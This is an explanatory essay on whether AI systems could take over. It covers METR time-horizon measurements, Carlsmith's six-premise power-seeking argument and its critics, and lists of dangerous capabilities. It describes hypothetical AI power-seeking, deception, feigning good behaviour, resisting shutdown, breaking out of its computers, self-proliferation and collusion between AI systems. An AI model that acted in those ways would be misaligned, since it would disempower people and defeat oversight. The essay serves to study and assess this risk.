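LeCun also has a technical argument, which he has made for years. A language model produces its output one piece at a time. Suppose that at every step it has a probability *e* of making a mistake, that mistakes at different steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the result. The probability of getting through *n* steps is then

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*.

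If a system has the same chance of error at every step and any error ruins the task, its chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 1% chance of error per step, it would complete a 500-step task only about 0.7% of the time. Such a system could seem impressive in a short conversation and still be useless for a month's work, and a takeover would presumably take many steps.

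The task is much more likely to succeed if the system can catch and repair its mistakes. If it repairs 99% of them, only one step in 10,000 leaves an uncorrected error, and the same task succeeds about 95% of the time. In the table, the error rate stays at 1% and only the share of errors repaired varies.

| Errors repaired | Chance of completing 500 steps | Steps it can complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
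| None | 0.7% | 69 |
| 50% | 8% | 138 |
| 90% | 61% | 693 |
| 99% | 95% | 6,931 |

All these figures assume that errors are independent, but in practice errors often come in bunches. A system may get everything wrong after misreading its instructions at the start, yet have no trouble when it reads them correctly. For a given average error rate, bunching makes success on long tasks more common than the formula predicts.

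The repairs also depend on assumptions. A programmer's tests can reveal a bug within seconds, but no test reveals on the first day that a research project was a bad idea. A second copy of the same model may not help if it has the same blind spot. Some mistakes also can't be undone. An agent (a system that carries out a series of actions by itself) can fix a bug and run the program again, but it can't undo alerting a security team. The argument therefore applies more strongly to a secret plan with human opponents than to ordinary work.

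LeCun was right that long tasks were a problem. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. But agents have since improved a great deal without any new kind of design. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in the length of tasks they can do mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

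In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin gives a similar explanation for why coding agents won over so many programmers at the end of 2025. He says more data and computing power made errors at each step so rare that handing over a well-specified task became quicker than doing it yourself. As far as he could tell, there had been no progress on world models or continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training), both of which people had described as necessary for agents that worked.

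### How long a task can machines finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the most widely followed measurements of this. It reports a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate. Length here is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and the AI system is usually several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

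1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a program can mark automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. For most of them, it pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the task as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest it relies on estimates.
3. It gives an AI agent six attempts at every task.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

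In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks. On the new collection, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, had a horizon of a little over five hours.

That month the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. The next model, Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Also in March, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

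The intervals are so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this set of tasks are unreliable.

In November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Cotra had given only a one-in-five chance that this length would pass about 40 hours this year. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates, however, so "a week" is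 a rough figure.

In an outside check of METR's statistics, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizon estimates were less certain, because a systematic error in those times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the progress since GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, looks less impressive as a result. This doesn't explain the growth since 2025, because the best models had already passed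 30 minutes by then.

METR's results also allow a rough test of whether errors are independent. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. If each attempt at a task of around that length had an independent, even chance of success, GPT-5 would pass all six attempts or fail all six on only about one task in 32. METR reports that it always succeeded on about a third of these tasks and always failed on another third, so the outcome depended much more on the task than on chance.

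This counts against the simple formula, but it gives the skeptics a different argument. Retrying helps only with tasks that a system sometimes gets right, so Wiblin concludes that companies can't yet remove people from work that includes tasks the system can't do at all.

### Is success half the time good enough?

Gary Marcus objects that a system that succeeds half the time isn't reliable. Horizons are indeed much shorter when a higher success rate is required. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizon at 80% success as 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its horizon at 50%. At the same ratio, a 16-hour horizon at 50% would be about three hours at 80%.

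We can estimate what a stricter standard would do. METR's curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two figures imply that *b* is about 0.81. On that curve, it would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. Half a minute is thus only a rough illustration, but it shows how far a good 50% score can be from dependable work.

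Marcus's objection is a strong argument against replacing a company's entire staff with AI, but as an argument about takeover, it mostly concerns timing. METR found very similar trends in time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates, and expects the same at higher rates. If horizons keep doubling every four months, the 80% horizon will reach today's 50% horizon in about ten months, and the 99% horizon will reach it in a little under three years. The trend might not last that long.

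How reliable an AI would need to be to take over depends on what happens when it fails. A hacker can attack hundreds of computers and benefit from the few attempts that succeed, but a plan that people would stop at its first visible failure needs a much higher chance of success.

### Work that nobody can mark automatically

METR's tasks have unusually clear instructions and measures of success, and the people it times start with no knowledge of the project. Wiblin thinks an employee who knew the software well might finish some of them in a tenth of the time. METR says agents do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons for all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

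The reason is probably how companies train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and the training strengthens whatever worked. This is easy when a program can check the answer, as in coding and much of mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a recent speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, and cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

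Records from inside the companies also suggest a large gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with those OpenAI and Google report for their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google.

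These ratios may exaggerate the gap. Naam's longer horizons are estimates from the models' scores on a general capability index, and some of the tasks staff assign may be impossible as stated. If a fifth of them were impossible, even a perfect system couldn't score above 80% at any task length. Naam replies to both objections.

A comparison at a success rate of around 50% is less sensitive to impossible tasks, and it still shows a substantial gap. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of a few hours on real research, compared with about a week on METR's tests. The agents also fail at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

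Other tests of real work show the same weakness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Wiblin describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a real shop and struggle with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who regards AI as a normal technology, said he was not surprised. But models are improving on such tasks too. A year ago METR rated every model "clearly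 below the bar" at designing evaluations, and Faisal reports that it now rates Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to tell how fast the gap is closing.

### Proofs without paws

At Davos, Hassabis said AI had begun to tackle unproved conjectures in mathematics. Later in the year, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Wiblin counts the disproof among the year's main evidence about AGI.

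No one could have produced that disproof by repeating existing knowledge, and LeCun doesn't claim otherwise, since he makes an exception for mathematics. The disproof shows that a single distance is a poor description of the gap between machines and people. The same systems can be behind a cat at some things and ahead of professional mathematicians at others, a profile researchers call "jagged". The disproof doesn't show that AI has good judgment or could control a robot, because mathematics is among the easiest fields to check.

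A skeptic therefore has to say which missing abilities a takeover would require. The cat's physical skill is the most obvious gap, but it may not matter much for gaining power, because an AI system could act through computers and through people it persuaded, paid or deceived. It probably matters more for keeping power, because power stations and chip factories need constant repair, and a system without capable robots would depend on human workers to do it.

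At Davos, Hassabis listed other gaps: learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory, and reasoning and planning. An AI carrying out a plan over months would need some way to remember what had happened and adapt to it, though written notes might partly make up for a poor memory. Hassabis also expects AGI to match the highest levels of human creativity, including coming up with breakthrough conjectures. Very few people can do that, and it is difficult to see why a takeover would require it.

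Foresight is the most important of the missing abilities, because taking over anything requires anticipating the results of one's actions. But LeCun's claim that language models lack it is too sweeping. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which every fix reveals new problems. An agent that can do this must be predicting some of the consequences of its actions, at least inside a computer. The trouble that AIs acting as managers have with staff and suppliers suggests that models are still weak at predicting how people will respond to them.

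LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is also more important than it sounds, because these are the two fields most relevant to AI research, and AI research is one way machines might acquire the abilities they still lack. OpenAI says it has already built a "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study that claims AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

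AI research also takes judgment, for example about which ideas to pursue, and OpenAI says that people still make those decisions. Wiblin warns that coding is only part of the work, and that staff spend less of their time on it as machines take it over. Machines could take many years longer to become good at the rest. If so, the need for human judgment will limit how much they can speed up research, however good they get at programming.

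### Later or never?

Even if the skeptics are right about every ability machines lack, that rules out a takeover only until machines acquire the abilities required for one. LeCun has founded a company to develop the missing ability he considers most important.

A large gap in ability can close in a short time. Hassabis said at Davos that today's systems are "nowhere near" human-level AGI, but at the same meeting he gave a 50% chance of reaching it within the decade and estimated that it would take five to ten years.

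Predictions about the gap have a poor record in both directions. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said making AI agents work would take another decade, but two months later he said they were transforming his profession. *AI 2027* had forecast a horizon of about four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025. A commenter on tdo's post pointed this out when GPT-5 reached only 25 minutes, and Naam argues that the forecast has become less accurate since then.

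LeCun may well be right that progress will be gradual, in the sense that no superhuman machine will appear overnight, but gradual progress can still be fast. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two. Gradual progress should at least give some warning if people can measure it, but METR has already had trouble finding tasks hard enough for the best models.

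If the dangerous abilities are ten years away, that leaves ten years to prepare, which would be very good news. Some preparation would be useful however the machines are designed, such as better security at AI companies and laws about who may shut a system down. Research on controlling language models is less certain to help, because some of it may have to be redone if LeCun is right that human-level machines will need a completely different design.

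## How can the case for takeover risk be stated without mentioning general intelligence?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes the fullest case for takeover risk that does not rely on the idea of general intelligence. He wrote the paper at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety. In it he estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070, though he cares less about the exact number than about giving people an argument they can dispute one step at a time.

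### Three properties in place of one

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties, which Carlsmith calls APS systems (for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware").

- A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, "grant significant power in today's world". His examples include scientific research, military strategy, hacking and persuasion.
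- It engages in *agentic planning* if it makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- It has *strategic awareness* if the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real world.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, has only the second property. It plans its moves using a model of the board, but nobody gains much power by playing Go, and its model covers nothing beyond the board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars are probably similar, because they plan routes and predict traffic, but their models don't include power.

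No existing system is an equally clear example of advanced capability alone. AlphaFold comes close, since it predicts protein shapes better than any person and doesn't plan anything, but predicting protein shapes is only a small part of scientific research. A clearer example would be an imaginary program that finds the security flaws in any software faster than the best hackers and only prints a list of them.

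Strategic awareness can't occur without planning, because Carlsmith defines it as a feature of the models a planner uses. The nearest thing would be a chatbot that could accurately explain what would happen if it got more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, but never used this knowledge to choose an action. Writing out a plan isn't enough to make it a planner, because a language model that produces an excellent business plan on request may only be predicting what such a plan would look like.

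Most adults can plan and understand power reasonably well, but we don't worry that any one of them will take over the world, because they lack the advanced capability. A program that has the capability but makes no plans is a tool. It may be very dangerous if someone misuses it, but it won't try to stop anyone from switching it off. The worry is about systems that have all three properties: advanced capability, the ability to plan, and an understanding of power.

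Under Carlsmith's definition, an APS system doesn't need to have simple or long-term goals, plan all the time, or alter itself. It also doesn't need continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, which Hassabis listed at Davos among the abilities machines still lack.

### Where generality drops out

Carlsmith says he does not think advanced capability requires "human-level AI", superintelligence or AGI. He complains in a footnote that people sometimes use "AGI" to mean little more than "the big AI thing". He also thinks the usual contrast between general and narrow AI confuses the tasks a system can learn with the tasks it can already do.

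Carlsmith's definition leaves open which powerful tasks a system has to be good at. The world's best hacker and propagandist could qualify even if it was bad at chemistry and couldn't fold a shirt. An APS system need not outperform humans in every strategically important field, which Carlsmith notes is an important difference from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Many smaller systems can also qualify together if they almost fully automate the tasks in question.

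He sometimes uses the word "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. But he says "very little will rest on the term" and invites anyone who dislikes it to substitute the list. He grants that these abilities vary separately but doesn't think this prevents comparisons, just as a mansion can be better to live in than a shack even though houses differ in many ways.

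Stating the case this way answers the version of the skeptical argument that says general intelligence is an incoherent idea. Someone who thinks general intelligence is impossible would have to say which of the three properties is impossible, or why no machine could combine them. AlphaGo already plans, and machines outperform people at many separate tasks. LeCun's count of possible visual tasks gives no reason to think a machine couldn't be good at hacking and also understand why power is useful.

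The distance version of the skeptical argument remains stronger. Carlsmith's planners use models of the world, and LeCun thinks language models lack a good enough world model. If he is right, APS systems may not be possible until there is a different kind of AI. But he and Carlsmith would then be disagreeing about when machines will have a fairly specific ability, which researchers can investigate without first agreeing on what "general" means.

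### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument has six premises, all about the period before 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway (40%).
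4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in ways nobody intended, and together they will do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Carlsmith based the 65% for feasibility on his own view of AI progress, informed by his colleagues' research. One colleague, Ajeya Cotra, had a model that gave better than even odds of "transformative" AI by 2070. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat lower, but he thought anything under 10% was "weirdly confident".

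He expected strong incentives because planning and strategic awareness seem useful, or even necessary, for much of the work people want done. He left a 20% chance that they aren't. In that case, collections of specialized tools might do nearly everything, and nobody would have much reason to build an APS system. Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialization is most relevant here, because it gives some reason to think companies might prefer other designs, even though it doesn't show that APS systems are impossible.

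Carlsmith explained the premise about alignment at the greatest length. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power, but developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it will meet. Training a system hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and tests should catch many problems before release. On the other hand, developers select systems for performance without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives. A system might also pretend to be better behaved than it is, or a company might release a risky one because its competitors are about to.

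A trillion dollars is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that the damage would never reach that level, mainly because smaller incidents would come first and people might respond to them. He thought there was a very big difference between damage on that scale and the disempowerment of humanity. But he reasoned that a world that had let such damage happen would already be in serious trouble, so he put the chance that it would then escalate to disempowerment at 40%.

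Multiplying the first five probabilities gives 5.4%, which is roughly Carlsmith's estimate for a takeover by this route. The sixth premise is a judgment about how bad a takeover would be, and including it brings the total to 5.1%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

He would have added a percentage point or two for cases of power-seeking that don't fit the premises. He also warned that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that when he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%.

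### What if only the first premise is in doubt?

Suppose a skeptic thinks APS systems are much less likely than Carlsmith does but accepts the rest of his argument. If *p* is the probability that such systems become feasible by 2070, then

P(catastrophe) = *p* × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079*p*.

If the probability that machines will have these abilities is 10%, which Carlsmith considers close to overconfident, the total risk is about 0.8%, compared with about 8% if they are certain to have them. A skeptic can therefore lower the estimate a great deal by doubting that machines will have these abilities, but can't lower it to zero without being sure that they won't. Even 0.8% is about one chance in 127 of permanently losing everything people care about in the future, which is a higher risk than engineers would accept for a bridge.

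In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The formula also suggests that he had become more pessimistic about something besides the speed of AI progress. Raising the probability of the first premise to 100% would bring the product to only 7.9%, and adding two points for other scenarios would still leave it just short of 10%.

Carlsmith (2025) went further that November in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, putting the probability that AI will destroy "the entire future of the human species" in double digits. He was about to join Anthropic, one of the companies building the technology, to help design the character of its Claude models. His estimate has no 2070 deadline, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

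The calculation above assumes that the other five probabilities stay the same when *p* changes, but the reasons for changing *p* may affect them too. Someone who expects APS systems to arrive in the 2060s, if at all, should also expect several more decades of safety research, which might make alignment easier, and little time for a disaster to unfold before 2070. Someone who thinks APS systems are nearly here should make the opposite adjustments. If progress is very fast, people will have less time to learn from failures, so the risk if *p* is 100% could be well above 8%.

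Carlsmith's 40% estimate for alignment partly reflects a training method in which developers don't choose a system's objectives directly. If LeCun is right that human-level machines will need a different design, their objectives might be easier or harder to control, so a skeptic who expects a new design can't use Carlsmith's later numbers without reconsidering them.

### How high should the bar be?

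Carlsmith concedes that his definition covers some systems that would not be very threatening, alone or even together. A system that outperformed every human engineer might qualify and still be easy to contain. He included such systems on purpose, because he preferred a necessary condition for danger to a sufficient one. He has never heard of a good capability threshold that is both, and he doubts one exists. The tasks that bring power also change as technology and society do.

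A stricter definition of the systems would lower the probability of the first premise but should raise some of the others, since systems that met it would be more dangerous. If it halved the chance that such systems become feasible, from 65% to 32.5%, and doubled the chance that their power-seeking grows into full disempowerment, from 40% to 80%, the total would still be 5.1%. A low probability for AGI therefore shouldn't simply replace the 65% in Carlsmith's calculation.

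Forecasters have given very different probabilities for APS systems and AGI. The forecasting company Good Judgment put Carlsmith's premises to a group of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith reports that in May 2023 they gave an 80% chance of APS systems, which don't have to be general, becoming feasible by 2070, but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. He says the two figures are compatible because the definitions differ, but he wonders whether the difference justifies such a large gap.

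The same people gave existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 only a 1% chance. When asked about AGI, they gave a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrived by 2070. They thought AGI had a 40% chance of arriving by then, so the overall chance of catastrophe is 2.4%. This is higher than their figure for APS systems, even though they thought AGI was less likely. The longer period explains some of the difference, perhaps most of it, but we would also expect a difference if they thought AGI would be more dangerous than a typical APS system.

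Carlsmith makes another concession that matters more for the generality premise. Behind his six premises is a broader picture, in which intelligent agents are an extremely powerful force and building agents much more intelligent than people is "playing with fire". People often support this picture by observing that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith calls this argument "far from airtight", pointing out that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

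Humans also owe much of their power to culture, technology and trade. A single person with no tools or education might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. If human dominance comes mainly from what people do in large groups, a system could outperform the best individuals at several important tasks and still be much weaker than a country. Carlsmith therefore suggests that the broader picture may need "fuller automation of human cognitive abilities" than his definition of advanced capability requires.

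Something close to generality could come back into the argument this way. This most directly threatens the premise about disempowerment, since a system that can't replace most human work may have difficulty keeping power over humans. If he had to choose a more precise threshold, Carlsmith would choose the point at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is about as demanding as the strongest economic definitions of AGI. He thinks the danger doesn't require that much automation, but he hasn't shown this.

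### Should anyone multiply six probabilities?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI says he thinks Carlsmith's method makes the risk look too small. He points out that people who want to seem reasonable tend to avoid extreme probabilities. If they give about 50% to each of *n* steps, their overall estimate will be about 1 in 2^*n*, whatever the subject, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

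Soares calls this the "multi-stage fallacy", and his example is the forecaster Nate Silver's attempt to break Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages. The stages weren't independent, because being an unusually good campaigner would help Trump at every one of them. Getting through the early stages was therefore a strong sign that he would get through the rest.

A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose three premises all depend on how well governments and companies handle AI. In half of all possible futures they handle it badly, and each premise has a 90% chance of being true. In the other half they handle it well, and each has a 10% chance. Every premise then has an even chance overall, and someone who treated them as independent would multiply 50% three times and get 12.5%. The true probability that all three hold is

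½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ = 36.5%,

or nearly three times as much.

Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so in principle they already allow for this. In the example, someone who learned that the first premise was true should raise their probability for the second from 50% to 82%. Soares doubts that people adjust their probabilities nearly enough when they only imagine learning that a premise is true, and Carlsmith had listed the same problem as a weakness of his method.

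As a partial check, Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises: that APS systems become feasible (65%), that aligning them is much harder than building misaligned ones that look attractive (35%), and that the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). Multiplying these probabilities again gives about 5%. He admits this is a weak test, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also notes that his totals are lower bounds, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

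He replies to Soares that some predictions do require many things to go a certain way, such as the prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. In such cases it is right to multiply the probabilities, provided the argument is divided into steps that are really separate. He thinks the argument here needs at least about three: machines have to arrive, alignment has to be a serious problem, and people have to fail to solve it.

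Soares also shows that the method can produce pessimistic estimates. Suppose humanity's survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith rightly objects that we might survive without all three. But his critics could raise a similar objection to his own premises, and the example shows that an estimate can depend heavily on which outcome someone breaks into steps.

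Using fewer premises can hide a disputed assumption. *Defending Alignment*, a commentary in a philosophy journal, discusses an argument by the philosopher Herman Cappelen and colleagues that has just two premises: AI systems will keep improving until they are extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. This argument also avoids the word "general". But calling the systems "extremely powerful" assumes that ability brings power, which many skeptics deny. Carlsmith's longer version at least makes this a separate premise that they can reject.

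The table shows how doubts about feasibility affect three sets of estimates. Soares gave his figures off the cuff and suspected they were too low.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
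| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 69% |
| Product if feasibility were 10% | 0.8% | 0.03% | 8% |
| Product if feasibility were certain | 7.9% | 0.3% | 81% |

The superforecasters' estimates multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave when asked about the whole argument. This is some evidence that Soares is right about the direction of the error, though even 1% is far from his own view.

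The probability that APS systems will be feasible is above 50% in all three columns, and the superforecasters put it higher than Carlsmith did. The totals differ so much because of the later premises. Even if everyone were certain that APS systems would be feasible, the estimates would still range from 0.3% to 81%. If Carlsmith changed only his disempowerment figure, to match the superforecasters', his total would fall to about 0.6%, a bigger drop than if he cut feasibility to 10%.

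Soares's high risk estimates may also depend on an idea of generality that Carlsmith doesn't use. Soares didn't follow the APS definition exactly. He had in mind systems that could reason long and deeply enough to invent things like self-replicating nanotechnology. He expected general systems to have a far more sudden impact than narrow ones, and in his exchange with Carlsmith he thought it plausible that this distinction explained part of their disagreement. Someone who leaves generality out of the argument may therefore have to be less confident than its most pessimistic defenders.

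### Objections from philosophers

One can reject nearly every premise without mentioning general intelligence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) lists several ways to do so. One can doubt that systems powerful enough to disempower humanity are technically feasible by 2070, or ask exactly what "disempowerment" means and whether the worst kinds will happen. One can even deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe, for instance because our successors might be wiser. The superforecasters gave 40% on that last point, which suggests that many people are at least unsure about it, though Carlsmith considers it more a question of ethics than of forecasting.

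The premises about alignment and damaging power-seeking both rely on the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad's own objection is that Carlsmith needs a much stronger claim, namely that many AI systems would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and that the leading arguments don't establish it.

If Thorstad is right, the correlation between premises that Soares emphasizes can also lower the estimated risk. A reader who lost confidence in the shared assumption would have to lower the probability of both premises. Halving each would cut Carlsmith's total to a quarter, or about 1.3%.

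Carlsmith conceded part of this before Thorstad's paper appeared. In his essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, he says he left the idea "too amorphous" in some of his previous work. He argues that one has to consider not only whether an AI would have some use for power, but also what it would have to do to get it, how likely it would be to fail, and how good its other options are. He thinks existing AI agents have many of the planning abilities and kinds of motivation that his argument requires, but he finds it much less clear that seizing power would be rational for them, even if they were superintelligent.

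## Which sets of abilities are said to be enough for a takeover, and do today's systems have them?

Carlsmith's argument depends on machines that outperform the best humans at some set of powerful tasks, but he doesn't specify which tasks. Other researchers have proposed lists of one to seven abilities. Today's systems clearly have some of these abilities, but nobody seems to have tested a single current system for all seven. The best evidence is about the shortest list, which contains only skill at AI research.

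### Nine dangerous capabilities

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, named nine abilities that AI developers should test for. The 21 co-authors included researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. By "extreme" they meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political disruption. The nine are:

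- *Cyber-offense*: finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems without getting caught.
- *Deception*: making people believe false things, and keeping track of what to hide from them.
- *Persuasion and manipulation*: changing people's beliefs, or getting them to do things they otherwise wouldn't.
- *Political strategy*: planning how to gain and use influence where many actors compete for it.
- *Weapons acquisition*: getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones.
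- *Long-horizon planning*: making plans with many dependent steps, and adapting them when something goes wrong.
- *AI development*: building new AI systems, or making existing ones better at dangerous tasks.
- *Situational awareness*: knowing that it is an AI model, and whether people are training it, testing it or using it.
- *Self-proliferation*: breaking out of the computers it runs on, earning money and running many other AI systems.

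Situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge of its own circumstances, differs from Carlsmith's strategic awareness, which is knowledge of what power would bring.

Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to combine several of the nine abilities, but didn't say that a takeover would require all of them. They left the question of which combinations would be most dangerous to later research. They also pointed out that a system may not need every ability itself, because a user, hired workers or other AI systems could supply the ones it lacks.

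### Four scenarios

In January 2026 two campaign groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched TakeOverBench, a website that combines these abilities into four takeover scenarios and tracks how close AI has come to each. PauseAI is not neutral, since it wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful systems, but the scores come from public tests.

| Scenario | Abilities needed |
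|---|---|
| AI gains access to weapons of mass destruction | 7 |
| AI influences people and institutions on a large scale | 6 |
| AI systems in powerful positions collude | 3 |
| AI improves itself until people can't control it | 1 |

The weapons and persuasion scenarios both require situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offense and self-proliferation, among other abilities. The collusion scenario requires only planning, situational awareness and political strategy, and the self-improvement scenario requires only the ability to develop AI.

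A scenario isn't more likely just because it requires fewer abilities. The collusion scenario requires few because it assumes people have already put AI systems in powerful positions, so the systems don't need to break in anywhere. The self-improvement scenario requires only one because it assumes the system would gain the others as it improved. These assumptions take the place of the missing abilities, and a skeptic can dispute them.

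TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* says that once AI systems have the abilities listed for a scenario, takeovers of that kind "become possible". This is much weaker than saying that an attempt would succeed against people trying to stop it.

### What do the scores measure?

The creators went through dozens of public benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and chose those that seemed most relevant to each ability. They split weapons into chemical and biological, and they have no benchmark for deception. For each benchmark they show the best score any model has achieved. In April 2026, TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page showed these results:

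| Ability | Benchmark | Best score | Model | Months since update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |
| Chemical weapons | ChemBench | 66% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |
| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% | Gemini 3 Pro | 4 |
| Persuasion | MakeMeSay | 60% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 |
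| Cyber-offense | CyBench | 55% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 |
| Biological weapons | Virology Capability Test | 48% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | GPT-5 | 7 |
| Long-horizon planning | METR's time horizon | 12% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |

The table combines scores from six different models, so it doesn't describe any single existing system, though it might roughly describe a team of systems, each doing what it does best. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. When the groups launched the site, they complained that nobody had run RepliBench on new models for almost a year.

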